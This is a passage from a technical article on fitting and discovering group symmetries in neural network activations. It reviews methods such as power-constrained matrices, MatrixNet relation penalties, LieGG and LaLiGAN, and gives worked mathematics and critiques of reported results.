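A quarter turn flips the sign of the activation along some directions, such as $a_1-a_2+a_3-a_4$ in the four-neuron layer. Suppose that 90% of the variance along one such direction follows this rule, while the other 10% changes unpredictably from one orientation to the next. The best least-squares factor for predicting the value after a quarter turn is then $-0.9$, because the unpredictable part shrinks the estimate toward zero. For a half turn, the best factor is $0.9$, but applying the quarter-turn factor twice gives $(-0.9)^2 = 0.81$ instead. Applying it four times gives about $0.66$, although the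 correct factor is 1 because four quarter turns return the image to where it started.

The choice of training images can also cause a mismatch. If all the originals are upright, the quarter-turn matrix is fitted using only activations of upright images as inputs. Squaring the matrix means applying it a second time, to the activation of an image already on its side, and the regression included no such inputs.

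### When an exact fit guarantees the group law

Suppose a set of inputs is closed under the group's transformations, and each transformation $g$ has a matrix $A_g$ that satisfies $A_g\psi(x) = \psi(gx)$ for every $x$ in the set. If the activations span all $d$ dimensions, the matrices form a representation of the group.

Because the set contains $hx$ along with $x$, the earlier calculation for $\rho$ applies, so $A_gA_h$ and $A_{gh}$ agree on every activation in the set. Two matrices that agree on vectors spanning the whole space are equal, so $A_gA_h = A_{gh}$. Similarly, $A_e\psi(x) = \psi(x)$ gives $A_e = I$. Setting $h = g^{-1}$ then gives $A_gA_{g^{-1}} = I$, so every $A_g$ is invertible.

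If the activations span only a subspace $V$, the group law holds on $V$ but can fail elsewhere. To fix this, we can replace each matrix $A_g$ with $A_gP + (I - P)$, where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto $V$. This matrix acts as before on $V$ and leaves vectors perpendicular to $V$ unchanged. Each $A_g$ maps $V$ to itself, so the new matrices multiply correctly on the whole space.

Real fits are not exact. If each matrix predicts every activation in the set to within a distance $\varepsilon$, then

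$$\|A_{gh}\psi(x) - A_gA_h\psi(x)\| \le (2 + \|A_g\|)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\|A_g\|$ is the most by which $A_g$ can stretch a vector. The direct prediction misses $\psi(ghx)$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The two-step prediction makes an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in its second step, and it also carries forward the error from its first step, stretched by $A_g$. For orthogonal matrices the bound is $3\varepsilon$.

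This bound applies to activations, not to the matrices. In directions where the activations barely vary, $A_{gh}$ and $A_gA_h$ can differ a great deal without affecting any prediction on the data. Anyone interpreting the entries or eigenvalues of a matrix should check the relations on the matrices as well as on the activations.

### How small errors grow

If $M^k = I$, every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $M$ satisfies $\lambda^k = 1$ and so has absolute value 1. A fitted matrix will miss this slightly, and each multiplication compounds the miss:

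| Size of eigenvalue | After 4 steps | After 36 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.08 | 2.04 | 7.2 |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

Such errors barely lower a one-step score. If a matrix is correct except that it makes every activation 2% too long, its one-step $R^2$ is 0.9996. After 100 steps, the prediction is about seven times the correct length, and $R^2$ is about $-38$. Errors in the angle of an eigenvalue grow more slowly. A matrix that turns a plane by 90.5 degrees instead of 90 is off by 2 degrees after 4 steps and by 50 degrees after 100.

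How much this matters depends on the group. Every element of C4 is a product of at most three quarter turns, so an eigenvalue of 1.02 matters little. But with the 36 hue shifts of Krey and colleagues, an eigenvalue can exceed 1 by no more than about 0.3% if the length is to stay within 10% of the right value after the last shift.

### Fitting all the powers of one matrix

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the mismatch between quarter and half turns by never fitting the half turn separately. They learn one matrix $M$ for the group generator $g$ and use its powers for everything else:

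$$\mathcal{L}_M = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,p}\,\|\psi(g^p x) - M^p\psi(x)\|^2, \qquad p = 1, \dots, |G|.$$

Here $x$ runs over the canonical inputs and $|G|$ is the number of elements in the group, which is four for quarter turns. (The matrix later serves a sparse autoencoder, but the two train independently.)

The entries of $M^p$ are polynomials of degree $p$ in the entries of $M$, so the simple least-squares formula no longer applies. Erdogan and Lucic use gradient descent starting from $M = I$, which is the right answer if the network is invariant. $M$ can still move far from $I$. In the sign-flipping direction above, the factor must change from 1 through 0 to nearly $-1$, and the loss falls the whole way.

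The last term of the loss deserves attention. For $p = |G|$ the image has come full circle, so the term is

$$\|\psi(x) - M^{|G|}\psi(x)\|^2,$$

which penalizes any departure of $M^{|G|}$ from the identity on the canonical activations. The sign-flipping direction gives an idea of its strength. Fitting a quarter turn alone gives the factor $-0.90$. Fitting one, two and three quarter turns together gives about $-0.955$, and including the full turn gives about $-0.979$. The fourth power is then $0.92$ instead of $0.66$. One-step prediction suffers very little, as the unexplained share of the variance rises from 0.190 to 0.196.

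The constraint is soft, and it applies only in directions that the activations occupy. Erdogan and Lucic leave open whether imposing $M^{|G|} = I$ exactly would improve the fit. In the example, an exact constraint would set the factor to $-1$ and give a true representation of C4, while raising the unexplained share only slightly, to 0.200.

The next table lists the activations $M$ acts on in each of the paper's networks and the share of the identity baseline's error that $M$ removes under C4, as calculated earlier from the paper's scores.

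| Network | Activation | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional autoencoder | 256 numbers from the middle layer, before the ReLU | 99% |
| Small fully connected autoencoder | 256 numbers from the middle layer, before the ReLU | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Pretrained encoder, no further training | 62% |
| Galaxy model (ConvNeXt) | 256 channels at each position | 37% |
| Blood-cell model (DinoBloom) | The token that summarizes the image | 48% |

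The last column, the share of error removed, is the most useful one for comparing networks. The identity matrix gets the full turn exactly right, so if an average score includes that turn, the convolutional autoencoder's baseline $R^2$ of 0.176 would mean about $-0.10$ over the other three rotations. The share of error removed avoids this problem because the full turn adds nothing to the identity's error. It was also steadier between versions of the work. In the workshop version, the identity baselines were 0.05 for the convolutional autoencoder and 0.49 for the fully connected one, well below the later 0.176 and 0.668. The $R^2$ for $M$ was 0.987, so $M$ removed 99% and 97% of the error, respectively.

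The split between small and large networks has several possible causes. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the image, so its activations must retain the orientation, and both small networks had trained on randomly rotated images. The galaxy model is also harder to fit because $M$ acts on one position at a time. Unless the vectors are first moved to their new positions, as in the work of Krey and colleagues, the fit compares different parts of the galaxy, and no matrix can match them well. A weak score there may reflect misaligned positions as much as the network itself.

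#### Adding reflections

One matrix is not enough for D4, so the revised version of the work adds a matrix $R$ for the flip. With $r$ for the quarter turn and $f$ for the flip, a loss over all eight elements is

$$\mathcal{L}_{M,R} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{p=1}^{4}\sum_{q=0}^{1}\|\psi(r^pf^q x) - M^pR^q\psi(x)\|^2.$$

Each element of D4 appears exactly once, as an optional flip followed by zero to three quarter turns. But when $x$ is canonical, this form of the loss applies $R$ only to activations of canonical inputs, not to those of turned or flipped images, so it doesn't penalize violations of $R^2 = I$ or $RMR = M^3$. These relations can fail even when all eight predictions are perfect.

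Drawing $x$ from the whole orbit fixes this. The loss then includes the error in predicting $\psi(frx)$ from $\psi(rx)$, and by the proof above, the matrices satisfy every relation if the fit is perfect and the activations span the space. This is unnecessary for C4, because powers of $M$ represent its elements. If $M\psi(x) = \psi(gx)$ and $M^2\psi(x) = \psi(g^2x)$, then $M$ sends $\psi(gx)$ to $\psi(g^2x)$.

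### MatrixNet and relation penalties

The other main approach builds part of the group law into the matrices and penalizes violations of the rest. Laird and colleagues presented it as MatrixNet at NeurIPS 2024, for a different problem. MatrixNet takes a group element, written as a sequence of generators (a *word*), and predicts some property of that element. The problem involves no images or activations to predict, but the same way of building matrices can be used for activations.

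The construction has four steps.

1. **Signed encoding.** Generator $g_i$ becomes a vector $v$ with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse becomes $-v$, and the identity becomes the zero vector.
2. **Matrix exponential.** A learned weight matrix $W$ turns $v$ into $n^2$ numbers, which fill an $n \times n$ matrix $A$. The matrix for the generator is $\exp(A)$.
3. **Products.** The matrix for a word is the product of the matrices for its generators, in order.
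4. **Prediction.** An ordinary network takes the entries of the product as input and computes the answer.

Multiplying $W$ by a signed code picks out one column, with a plus or minus sign, so in the basic version each generator has its own freely adjustable matrix $A_i$, with $M_{g_i} = \exp(A_i)$ and $M_{g_i^{-1}} = \exp(-A_i)$. The product of these two matrices is exactly $I$ for any weights.

Laird and colleagues also tested three variants. MatrixNet-LN replaces $W$ with a product of two weight matrices. MatrixNet-NL puts a nonlinear function between them. This function has to be odd, such as $\tanh$, so that inverses still cancel. MatrixNet-MC restricts $A$ to blocks along the diagonal.

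None of this enforces the relations that distinguish one group from another. For those, MatrixNet adds a penalty. Write each relation as a word $r_i$ that equals the identity in the group, and let $M_{r_i}$ be the corresponding matrix product. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} = \sum_i \|M_{r_i} - I\|.$$

For D4 it has three terms, $\|M_r^4 - I\|$, $\|M_f^2 - I\|$ and $\|M_fM_rM_fM_r - I\|$.

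A few relations suffice because every other equation in the group follows from them. If two words stand for the same element, we can turn one into the other by inserting or deleting relations and canceling inverses. When the relations hold exactly, these steps leave the matrix product unchanged. When a relation has an error $\delta$, one step that uses it changes the product by at most $\|P\|\,\delta\,\|Q\|$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the products of the matrices to the left and right of the change. Longer words can need more steps, and $\|P\|$ and $\|Q\|$ can be larger, so the effect of relation errors grows with word length, much as eigenvalue errors do.

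*Unsupervised Learning of Inter-Object Relationships via Group Homomorphism* (2026) uses a more direct penalty, $\|\rho(g_1g_2) - \rho(g_1)\rho(g_2)\|^2$ for pairs of transformations. It suits problems where the generators are unknown, but covering every pair scales badly to large groups. D4 has 64 pairs but is defined by only three relations. S10, the group of all rearrangements of ten items, has about $10^{13}$ pairs but is defined by only 45 relations between its nine swaps of neighboring items.

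Both penalties are zero when every matrix is the identity, so something else has to prevent that solution. The 2026 paper adds a loss that keeps the learned values from varying too little. In MatrixNet the prediction task does the job, and for activations the regression can do it:

$$\sum_{s}\mathbb{E}_x\|\psi(sx) - A_s\psi(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i\|A_{r_i} - I\|_F^2,$$

where $s$ runs over the generators. Unlike the full-turn term of Erdogan and Lucic, this penalty also acts in directions that the activations never reach. (They considered the complete MatrixNet architecture too large for activations with around a thousand entries, and therefore optimize $M$ directly.)

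### What the relation penalty achieved on braids

Laird and colleagues ran their main test on the infinite braid group B3, which describes the ways of braiding three strands. It has two generators, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, each of which crosses two neighboring strands, and one relation, $\sigma_1\sigma_2\sigma_1 = \sigma_2\sigma_1\sigma_2$. The task was to predict three whole numbers that measure how complicated an algebraic object becomes when the braid acts on it. Mathematicians have no general formula for these numbers in braid groups with more than three strands.

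On words of up to eight generators, a transformer got 42% of the numbers right, a fully connected network 89% and an LSTM (a recurrent network) 93%. The basic MatrixNet got 95%, MatrixNet-MC got 99%, and LN and NL both scored 99.9%. All the models had between 42,000 and 64,000 parameters.

A harder test used words of up to seven generators for training and words of eight, nine and ten for testing. LN and NL stayed almost perfect. The basic and MC variants kept higher accuracy than the fully connected network and the LSTM, but their squared errors grew very large, apparently because a few predictions were far too large. Laird and colleagues then measured the distance between the matrices for the two sides of the braid relation and, for comparison, between the matrices for two words that stand for different braids, $\sigma_1\sigma_1\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_2\sigma_2\sigma_1$. The last column,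 calculated from their averages, is the first distance divided by the second.

| Variant | Distance, same braid | Distance, different braids | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatrixNet | 13.63 | 33.64 | 0.41 |
| MatrixNet-MC | 2.58 | 9.60 | 0.27 |
| MatrixNet-LN | 0.071 | 4.96 | 0.014 |
| MatrixNet-NL | 0.066 | 4.99 | 0.013 |

The ratio is a fairer comparison than the raw distance because larger matrices with larger entries produce larger distances. In the training settings listed for the braid task, the basic variant used 14 by 14 matrices, MC used three 8 by 8 blocks, and LN and NL used 10 by 10 matrices. LN and NL respect the relation about thirty times better than the basic variant when measured by the ratio, and about two hundred times better when measured by the raw distance.

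The variants with small relation errors are the ones that handled longer words, as one would expect from the rewriting argument. But with only four variants of different sizes, the experiment can't isolate the cause. LN's advantage, for example, has to come from easier training or from the smaller matrices, because two weight matrices in a row can't produce any $A$ that a single one couldn't.

Most variants reached their final accuracy well before the end of the 100 passes through the data, and the remaining passes mainly made the matrices satisfy the group's relations more closely. Stopping training when the prediction error levels off may therefore give a worse group representation than the same model could have learned.

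### From nearly a group representation to an exact one

A penalty or a soft full-turn term leaves some error in the relations, but an exact group representation may still be close to the matrices. The Gowers–Hatami theorem, from *Inverse and stability theorems for approximate representations of finite groups* (2015), shows when this holds for finite groups and unitary matrices (the complex counterpart of orthogonal ones). If the matrices satisfy $\rho(gh) \approx \rho(g)\rho(h)$ on average over all pairs, then some exact group representation is close to them, though it may need a space of higher dimension. *Succinct arguments for QMA from standard assumptions via compiled nonlocal games* (2024), a paper on quantum cryptography, extends the result to averages that weight some transformations more than others.

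Matrices fitted without constraints are not unitary, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. For a cyclic group, a simple alternative is to diagonalize $M$, move each eigenvalue to the nearest solution of $\lambda^{|G|} = 1$, and change back to the original coordinates. Under C4, an eigenvalue of $-0.979$ becomes $-1$ and $1.02i$ becomes $i$, after which $M^4 = I$ holds exactly. The held-out test should then be repeated with the rounded matrix. Eigenvalues near zero need particular care because they belong to directions that the original matrix could hardly predict, and rounding assigns them a symmetry with little support from the data.

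### A perfect score without the group

Laird and colleagues also tested MatrixNet on S10. Given a sequence of up to 64 swaps of neighboring items, the model had to predict the *order* of the resulting permutation. The order is the number of times one must repeat a permutation to return every item to its place, and permutations in S10 have 16 possible orders.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 100% |
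| LSTM | 77.3% |
| True 10 by 10 permutation matrices with a classifier | 87% |
| MatrixNet-LN | 99.4% |
| MatrixNet-NL | 100% |
| MatrixNet-MC, five 2 by 2 blocks | 100% |

S10 has no two-dimensional irreducible representations, although the paper uses them to motivate its 2 by 2 blocks. (A group representation is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits its matrices into smaller blocks.) The four smallest irreducible representations of S10 have dimensions 1, 1, 9 and 9.

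A representation of S10 by 2 by 2 matrices can't give every permutation its own matrix. Suppose we divide the ten items into five pairs. The five swaps within pairs commute and together generate 32 different permutations. In a representation, the matrices for these permutations also commute, and each squares to the identity, so a single change of coordinates makes all of them diagonal with entries $1$ or $-1$. Only four such 2 by 2 matrices exist, so some permutation other than the identity must map to the identity matrix.

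The permutations that map to the identity matrix form a *normal subgroup*, meaning a subgroup that relabeling the items doesn't change. S10 has only three: the identity alone, the even permutations (A10), and S10 itself. The first is ruled out, so every even permutation maps to the identity matrix. A 2 by 2 group representation of S10, or five such blocks side by side, can therefore only distinguish even permutations from odd ones.

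MatrixNet-MC scored 100%, so its matrices violate the relations of S10. If it had learned a group representation, its classifier would have received only two different inputs and could have predicted at most two of the sixteen orders. The classifier must therefore use information in the violations, but it is unclear how it extracts the order from them.

The other rows also show that accuracy on this task is weak evidence that a model has learned the group law. The fully connected network builds no matrices for the generators and was just as accurate, while the true permutation matrices, which satisfy every relation and contain all the information needed, did worse. Laird and colleagues conclude that learned matrices have an advantage over fixed ones. That may be right for this classifier, but higher accuracy need not come from a better representation of the group. They report relation errors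 for braids but not for S10.

The test data may also have been easier than intended, because Laird and colleagues did not keep the permutations in the training and test sets apart. They argue that overlap is unlikely because 500,000 samples cover at most 13.7% of S10, but even with uniform sampling, up to about one test permutation in eight would also occur in training. Random swaps of neighbors make repeats more common, since 64 swaps don't shuffle ten items thoroughly.

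The exponential of a real matrix always has a positive determinant, so the 10 by 10 variants of MatrixNet can't produce a permutation matrix that swaps two items, which has determinant $-1$. They can still produce other faithful 10 by 10 representations of S10. For example, if every swap also flips the sign of the direction in which all ten entries are equal, its determinant becomes $+1$. The determinant restriction is more serious for activations, because the network under study has already fixed how they transform. If mirroring an image reverses an odd number of independent directions in the activations, the exponential of a real $d \times d$ matrix can't reproduce that change exactly, but a directly fitted matrix can.

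## Finding a symmetry that is not known in advance

The regressions so far start from a chosen transformation, but a network may also respond in a regular way to changes nobody thought to test. Methods for finding such symmetries differ mainly in the information they require. Some need the exact transformation between the two inputs of each pair. Others need pairs with an unexplained signal attached, a trained network, or only data. When a method requires less information, more false symmetries are consistent with the evidence, so its results need more checking.

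Most of these methods were designed for raw data, and several train a new encoder instead of analyzing an existing network. Applying them to activations takes some adaptation.

### Labeled transformations

Jin, Shrivastava and Fletcher (2024), in *Learning Group Actions on Latent Representations*, assume that every training pair $x_1, x_2$ comes with the group element $g$ that relates them. An encoder $E$ turns an image into a vector with two parts, and a decoder $D$ turns the vector back into an image. For rotations of the plane, they cut the varying part into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by the known angle. The invariant part stays as it is. The loss compares images:

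$$\ell\bigl(x_2,\, D(g\cdot E(x_1))\bigr) + \ell\bigl(x_1,\, D(g^{-1}\cdot E(x_2))\bigr).$$

Unlike the earlier regression, which fitted an unknown matrix to fixed activations, this method fixes the matrices and uses training to find coordinates in which they are correct.

The method can handle changes that the image alone doesn't determine. One of the five data sets shows rotating digits, most of them partly covered by a small white square that doesn't move. Two digits that differ only behind the square give the same image, but their rotated versions differ. On this data set, the method reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.55 (higher is better), against 14.05 for an earlier model based on the assumption that the whole image rotates. On digits without squares, the gap was smaller, 26.07 against 21.97.

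When Jin and colleagues swapped parts between two images, the shape of the digit moved with the varying part and the white square moved with the invariant part. One might instead expect the invariant part to hold the digit's identity and the varying part to hold only its angle. But several pairs of numbers that all turn together can also store a shape in their lengths and in the angles between them, so it would be a mistake to call such a subspace "the orientation".

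### Unlabeled action signals

*Homomorphism Autoencoder* (Keurti, Pan and colleagues, 2023) requires less information. An agent acts on an object and records a sequence $o_1, u_1, o_2, u_2, o_3$ of images $o$ and action signals $u$. Each signal identifies an action but contains no information about its effect or about how actions combine. In the experiments, a fixed random network produces $u$ by scrambling the true parameters of each movement. In the main experiment, $u$ consists of 50 numbers.

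A trainable network $\varphi$ turns each signal into a square matrix, and $\rho(u) = \exp(\varphi(u))$ acts on the encoded images. The prediction loss covers one step and two:

$$\|E(o_2) - \rho(u_1)E(o_1)\|^2 + \|E(o_3) - \rho(u_2)\rho(u_1)E(o_1)\|^2.$$

A reconstruction loss also compares the decoded predictions with the real images. Keurti and colleagues prove that if the learned maps are continuous and minimize the combined loss, then $\rho$ is a nontrivial group representation on the space that the encoded images span. The proof assumes that the group is compact, the actions cover the whole group, and the images determine the object's state.

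The two-step loss is useful because real fits are inexact and it penalizes errors that compound. They justify it differently, by pointing out that one-step prediction permits a trivial solution in which every image has the same code and every action is the identity matrix. But this solution also gives perfect two-step predictions, and the reconstruction loss rules it out. Nor is the second step needed to enforce the group law, because exact one-step predictions for all images and actions already imply it, by the argument in the previous section.

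In one experiment, the actions shifted a heart shape horizontally and vertically, with the heart re-entering on the opposite side. With eight latent dimensions and a penalty that favors block-diagonal matrices, the model learned to represent movement along each axis as rotation in a separate plane, leaving the other four dimensions unchanged. It was trained on two-step sequences, but over 128 steps it still predicted images better than a network with no group structure. When the experiment used three different shapes, they could be distinguished along a single direction within the four unchanged dimensions.

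For a rabbit rotating in three dimensions, the model learned blocks of size 3 and 5. A single block of size 3 would not be enough, because a vector in three-dimensional space doesn't change when it rotates about its own axis, so it can't represent a full orientation.

The same loss could work on an existing network, with its activations in place of $E(o)$. Only $\varphi$ would then need training, and the reconstruction loss would be unnecessary because frozen activations can't collapse.

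### A trained network: LieGG

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, look for continuous symmetries in a network that has finished training. They need its gradients but no transformed inputs. (Finding symmetries among the network's weights is a separate problem.)

Suppose a function $f$ with a single output is invariant under the family $\exp(tA)$, so that

$$f(\exp(tA)\,x) = f(x) \quad\text{for every } t \text{ and } x.$$

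Differentiating at $t=0$ gives

$$\nabla f(x)^\top A x = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,A_{ij}\,x_j = 0.$$

The vector $Ax$ is the direction in which the input starts to move, and $f$ must not change in that direction. Conversely, if the equation holds at every $x$, it holds all along the path $\exp(tA)x$, so $f$ is constant on the path.

At a given input, $x$ and the gradient are known, so this is one linear equation in the $d^2$ entries of $A$. The coefficients of these equations for many inputs form a matrix $K$ with one row per input and $d^2$ columns. The symmetries are its null space. In practice, Moskalev and colleagues compute a singular value decomposition of $K$, keep the right singular vectors whose singular values are close to zero, and reshape each one into a $d\times d$ matrix.

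Take $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Its gradient is $(2x_1, 2x_2)$, and the equation becomes

$$2\bigl(A_{11}x_1^2 + (A_{12}+A_{21})\,x_1x_2 + A_{22}x_2^2\bigr) = 0.$$

The input $(1,0)$ gives $A_{11}=0$, and $(0,1)$ gives $A_{22}=0$. The input $(1,1)$ then gives $A_{12} = -A_{21}$. More inputs add nothing new, so the solutions are

$$A = c\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

the multiples of the infinitesimal generator of rotations. Nobody told the method to look for rotations. For $x_1^2+4x_2^2$ the same steps give $A_{12} = -4A_{21}$, a generator that moves points along ellipses.

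Moskalev and colleagues tested the method on a perceptron that had learned a function of two five-dimensional vectors. The function doesn't change when the same rotation is applied to both vectors. The recovered matrices closely matched infinitesimal rotations even with a small training set, and larger training sets made the network closer to invariant.

For a 28 by 28 image, $A$ would have 614,656 unknowns, so for images the method uses a 2 by 2 matrix that acts on pixel positions and has only four. On rotated handwritten digits, the method recovered rotation from both a shallow and a deeper network, but the result from the shallow network also included some scaling and shearing. The singular values fell less sharply than in the synthetic test, which indicates that the networks were only partly invariant.

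The singular values also measure invariance at each layer. Moskalev and colleagues measured it in seven-layer perceptrons trained in different ways. The degree of invariance in the last two layers was almost the same whatever the training, but it differed in the intermediate layers. The symmetry of a network's output is therefore a poor predictor of the symmetry of its intermediate layers.

### From a hidden layer to the output

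To use LieGG on activations, let $h$ be the part of the network after the chosen layer and $a$ an activation at that layer. With $J_h(a)$ for the matrix of derivatives of $h$, the condition is

$$J_h(a)\,A\,a = 0 \quad\text{for every activation } a.$$

Each input now gives one equation per output. If rotating the image doesn't affect the output, and $\exp(tL)$ predicts how the activations change as the image rotates, then $L$ solves these equations.

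Many other matrices solve them too. Suppose the layer feeds directly into a linear readout, $h(a) = Wa$, with $C$ independent outputs. If the activations span the space, the condition reduces to $WA = 0$, whose solutions form a space of dimension $d^2 - Cd$. With $d = 256$ and ten classes, that is 62,976 of the 65,536 dimensions. These matrices move activations in directions that do not affect the readout's output, and they need not correspond to any change in the image.

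The problem is milder at earlier layers, where the derivatives vary from input to input, but the data also introduce false solutions. If the activations span only $r$ dimensions, every $A$ that is zero on their span is a solution, which adds $d(d-r)$ dimensions to the solution space. Using too few inputs has a similar effect. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn of such spurious null directions in *LieDiscover*, a method that finds formulas for the symmetries of differential equations, and they check candidates before accepting them.

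If the output does change with the image, as in a network that estimates orientation, the null space will miss the symmetry altogether. The condition then needs a second unknown matrix $B$ for the output:

$$J_h(a)\,A\,a = B\,h(a).$$

This is still linear in the unknowns, so a null-space computation still works. It also has more solutions to sort through.

The other obstacle is size. For $d = 256$, $K$ has 65,536 columns. Its null space can be computed from the square matrix $K^\top K$, but that matrix has 4.3 billion entries, which take up 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. Projecting the activations onto their 30 largest principal components first would reduce this to 810,000 entries and remove the directions that the data never reach, but it might also discard part of the symmetry.

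LieGG also finds only continuous families of symmetries, so it can miss reflections. If a network is symmetric under quarter turns but not under rotations by the angles between them, that symmetry has no infinitesimal generator for LieGG to find.

Two papers from 2026 refine this kind of search. Both apply it to functions of raw inputs, but the function could equally be the map from a layer's activations to an output.

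*Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (Karjol, Shubham and AP, 2026) restricts the search to rotations in $n$ dimensions. For even $n$, any one-parameter family of such rotations turns $n/2$ perpendicular planes at fixed rates $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$. The model learns the planes and rates while learning to predict the output. If the output is invariant under the rotations, it can contain only frequencies $m = (m_1, m_2, \dots)$ in the planes' angles $\theta_k$ that satisfy $\sum_k m_k\lambda_k = 0$. With rates 1 and 2, for example, the output may depend on $2\theta_1 - \theta_2$, which stays constant as the planes turn, but not on $\theta_1$ alone. The frequencies present in the output thus reveal the ratio of the rates.

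*Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (Karjol, Laxmi and AP, 2026) starts from the same equation as LieGG but trains an estimator on many functions at once. The main test used functions on a sphere in five dimensions, with symmetry groups of dimension 0 to 10. The estimator was trained on 40,005 functions and tested on 2,016 new ones. When it had few samples of each function, it found the dimension of the symmetry group more reliably than fitting each function separately. For another family of functions, ordinary least squares was already good enough. The paper also treats symmetries whose direction varies from point to point, and notes that a single output rules out only one direction at each point. This is the local version of the problem with the linear readout.

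### Data alone: LieGAN and LaLiGAN

A real symmetry of the activations should turn each activation into one that some input could produce. We can test this by comparing the distributions of the original and transformed activations, but not from the gradients of $h$.

LieGAN, published in 2023, makes such a comparison on raw data. It learns one or more infinitesimal generators $L_i$, draws random coefficients $w_i$, and applies $\exp(\sum_i w_iL_i)$ to the data. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the transformed data from the originals. Training adjusts the $L_i$ until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

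A Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction looks the same after any rotation, whatever the data represent. If a layer's activations are roughly Gaussian after rescaling, the method can therefore return rotations that have nothing to do with the inputs.

The same four researchers extended LieGAN to nonlinear transformations. Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery*, introduce LaLiGAN, which adds an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$. A group element acts on the data as

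$$x \;\mapsto\; D\Bigl(\exp\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i w_iL_i\bigr)\,E(x)\Bigr), \qquad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The encoder moves the data to a latent space, a sampled matrix transforms the latent vector, and the decoder returns it to the original space. With $C$ for the discriminator, the two main losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|D(E(x)) - x\|^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log C(E(x)) + \log\bigl(1 - C(\exp(\textstyle\sum_i w_iL_i)E(x))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

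The discriminator maximizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$, while the generators and the encoder minimize it. Another term pushes the $L_i$ away from zero. Without it, $L_i = 0$ would be an easy solution, because no discriminator can detect a transformation that does nothing.

For systems that evolve in time, each data point is a pair of consecutive states, and the same matrix transforms both. The discriminator can then detect transformed pairs that violate the dynamics, which is a stricter test than comparing single states.

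The combined map is a true group action if the decoder undoes the encoder on the data and the matrices map the set of latent vectors to itself. Training meets these conditions only approximately. In one test, Yang and colleagues applied a transformation up to 40 times in a row, passing through the encoder and decoder each time, and compared the result with applying the corresponding power of the transformation once. The squared error stayed at around 0.01.

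#### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove that encoders and decoders with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate a nonlinear group action in this form, over any bounded part of the group. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The group is compact. Rotations qualify, but unlimited translations don't.
- The data form a compact manifold, and the group acts on it smoothly and properly (a technical condition that always holds for compact groups).
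- The action is free, so only the identity leaves any data point unchanged. A blank image violates this.
- The set of orbits is simply connected, which means that every loop in it can shrink to a point.

The proof picks a canonical point in each orbit and writes every data point as a group element $g$ applied to a canonical point. The encoder stores the entries of the matrix for $g$, followed by some numbers that identify the orbit. Transforming the data point multiplies the stored matrix and leaves the other numbers unchanged, so the transformation acts linearly on the encoding.

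This requires canonical points that vary continuously from orbit to orbit, and the last condition doesn't guarantee them. One counterexample is the unit sphere in four dimensions, with the group rotating two perpendicular planes at the same rate. The action is free and the orbits form an ordinary sphere, which is simply connected, but no continuous choice of canonical points exists. The theorem's conclusion is still true, because Mostow and Palais proved that every smooth action of a compact group on a compact manifold fits inside some representation of the group, even if the action isn't free.

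In either version, the result concerns what the networks can express. Training may still fail to find a suitable latent space, and the user has to choose its dimension.

#### The reaction-diffusion experiment

The main experiment used a simulated chemical system on a 100 by 100 grid, so each state had 10,000 numbers. The latent space had two dimensions and the model learned one generator:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix}0.06 & -3.07\\ 3.05 & -0.04\end{pmatrix}.$$

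$L$ is close to an exact infinitesimal rotation, which is skew-symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries that are negatives of each other. The eigenvalues of $L$ are about $0.01 \pm 3.06i$, so $\exp(tL)$ stretches latent vectors by about 2% per full turn.

Yang and colleagues score a symmetry by its logit invariance error, which is how much the discriminator's output changes when the data are transformed. The table also includes a control that keeps LaLiGAN's encoder and decoder but replaces the learned $L$ with an exact rotation.

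| System | LaLiGAN, learned $L$ | Same encoder, exact rotation | LieGAN, no encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction-diffusion | 0.00279 | 0.00284 | 0.0311 |
| Pendulum | 0.00533 | 0.0157 | 0.0211 |
| Predators and prey | 0.00521 | 0.00568 | 0.405 |

On the reaction-diffusion system, LaLiGAN's error is about one eleventh of LieGAN's (0.00279 against 0.0311). The exact rotation does almost as well, so the improvement comes from the encoder. The learned entries of $L$ matter more for the pendulum, where the latent paths are ellipses and $L$ has off-diagonal entries of $-5.24$ and $2.16$. A discriminator that has learned little also gives a low error, which is a weakness of the score.

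When Yang and colleagues fitted an equation of motion in the latent space, they got $\dot z_1 = 0.91z_2$ and $\dot z_2 = -0.91z_1$, which describes a rotation. Moving around the latent circle is therefore the same as moving forward or backward in time. This makes the discovered symmetry less surprising, since the data came from a single simulation that settles into a cycle, and an encoder can place any cycle on a circle. The experiment shows that LaLiGAN can find such a circle in 10,000 dimensions without labels, but it does not show that the system has a spatial symmetry.

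The matrix $L$ acts on LaLiGAN's latent space rather than on the network's activations, so someone studying an existing network also has to explain the encoder. If the symmetry is linear on the activations, they could avoid this by running LieGAN directly on them.

### How latent discovery fails

Yang and colleagues describe two ways in which the latent space can defeat the search.

**Collapse to a line.** The encoder may place all the data on a line, such as $z_1 = z_2$. A generator of the form

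$$L = \begin{pmatrix} a & -a\\ -b & b\end{pmatrix}$$

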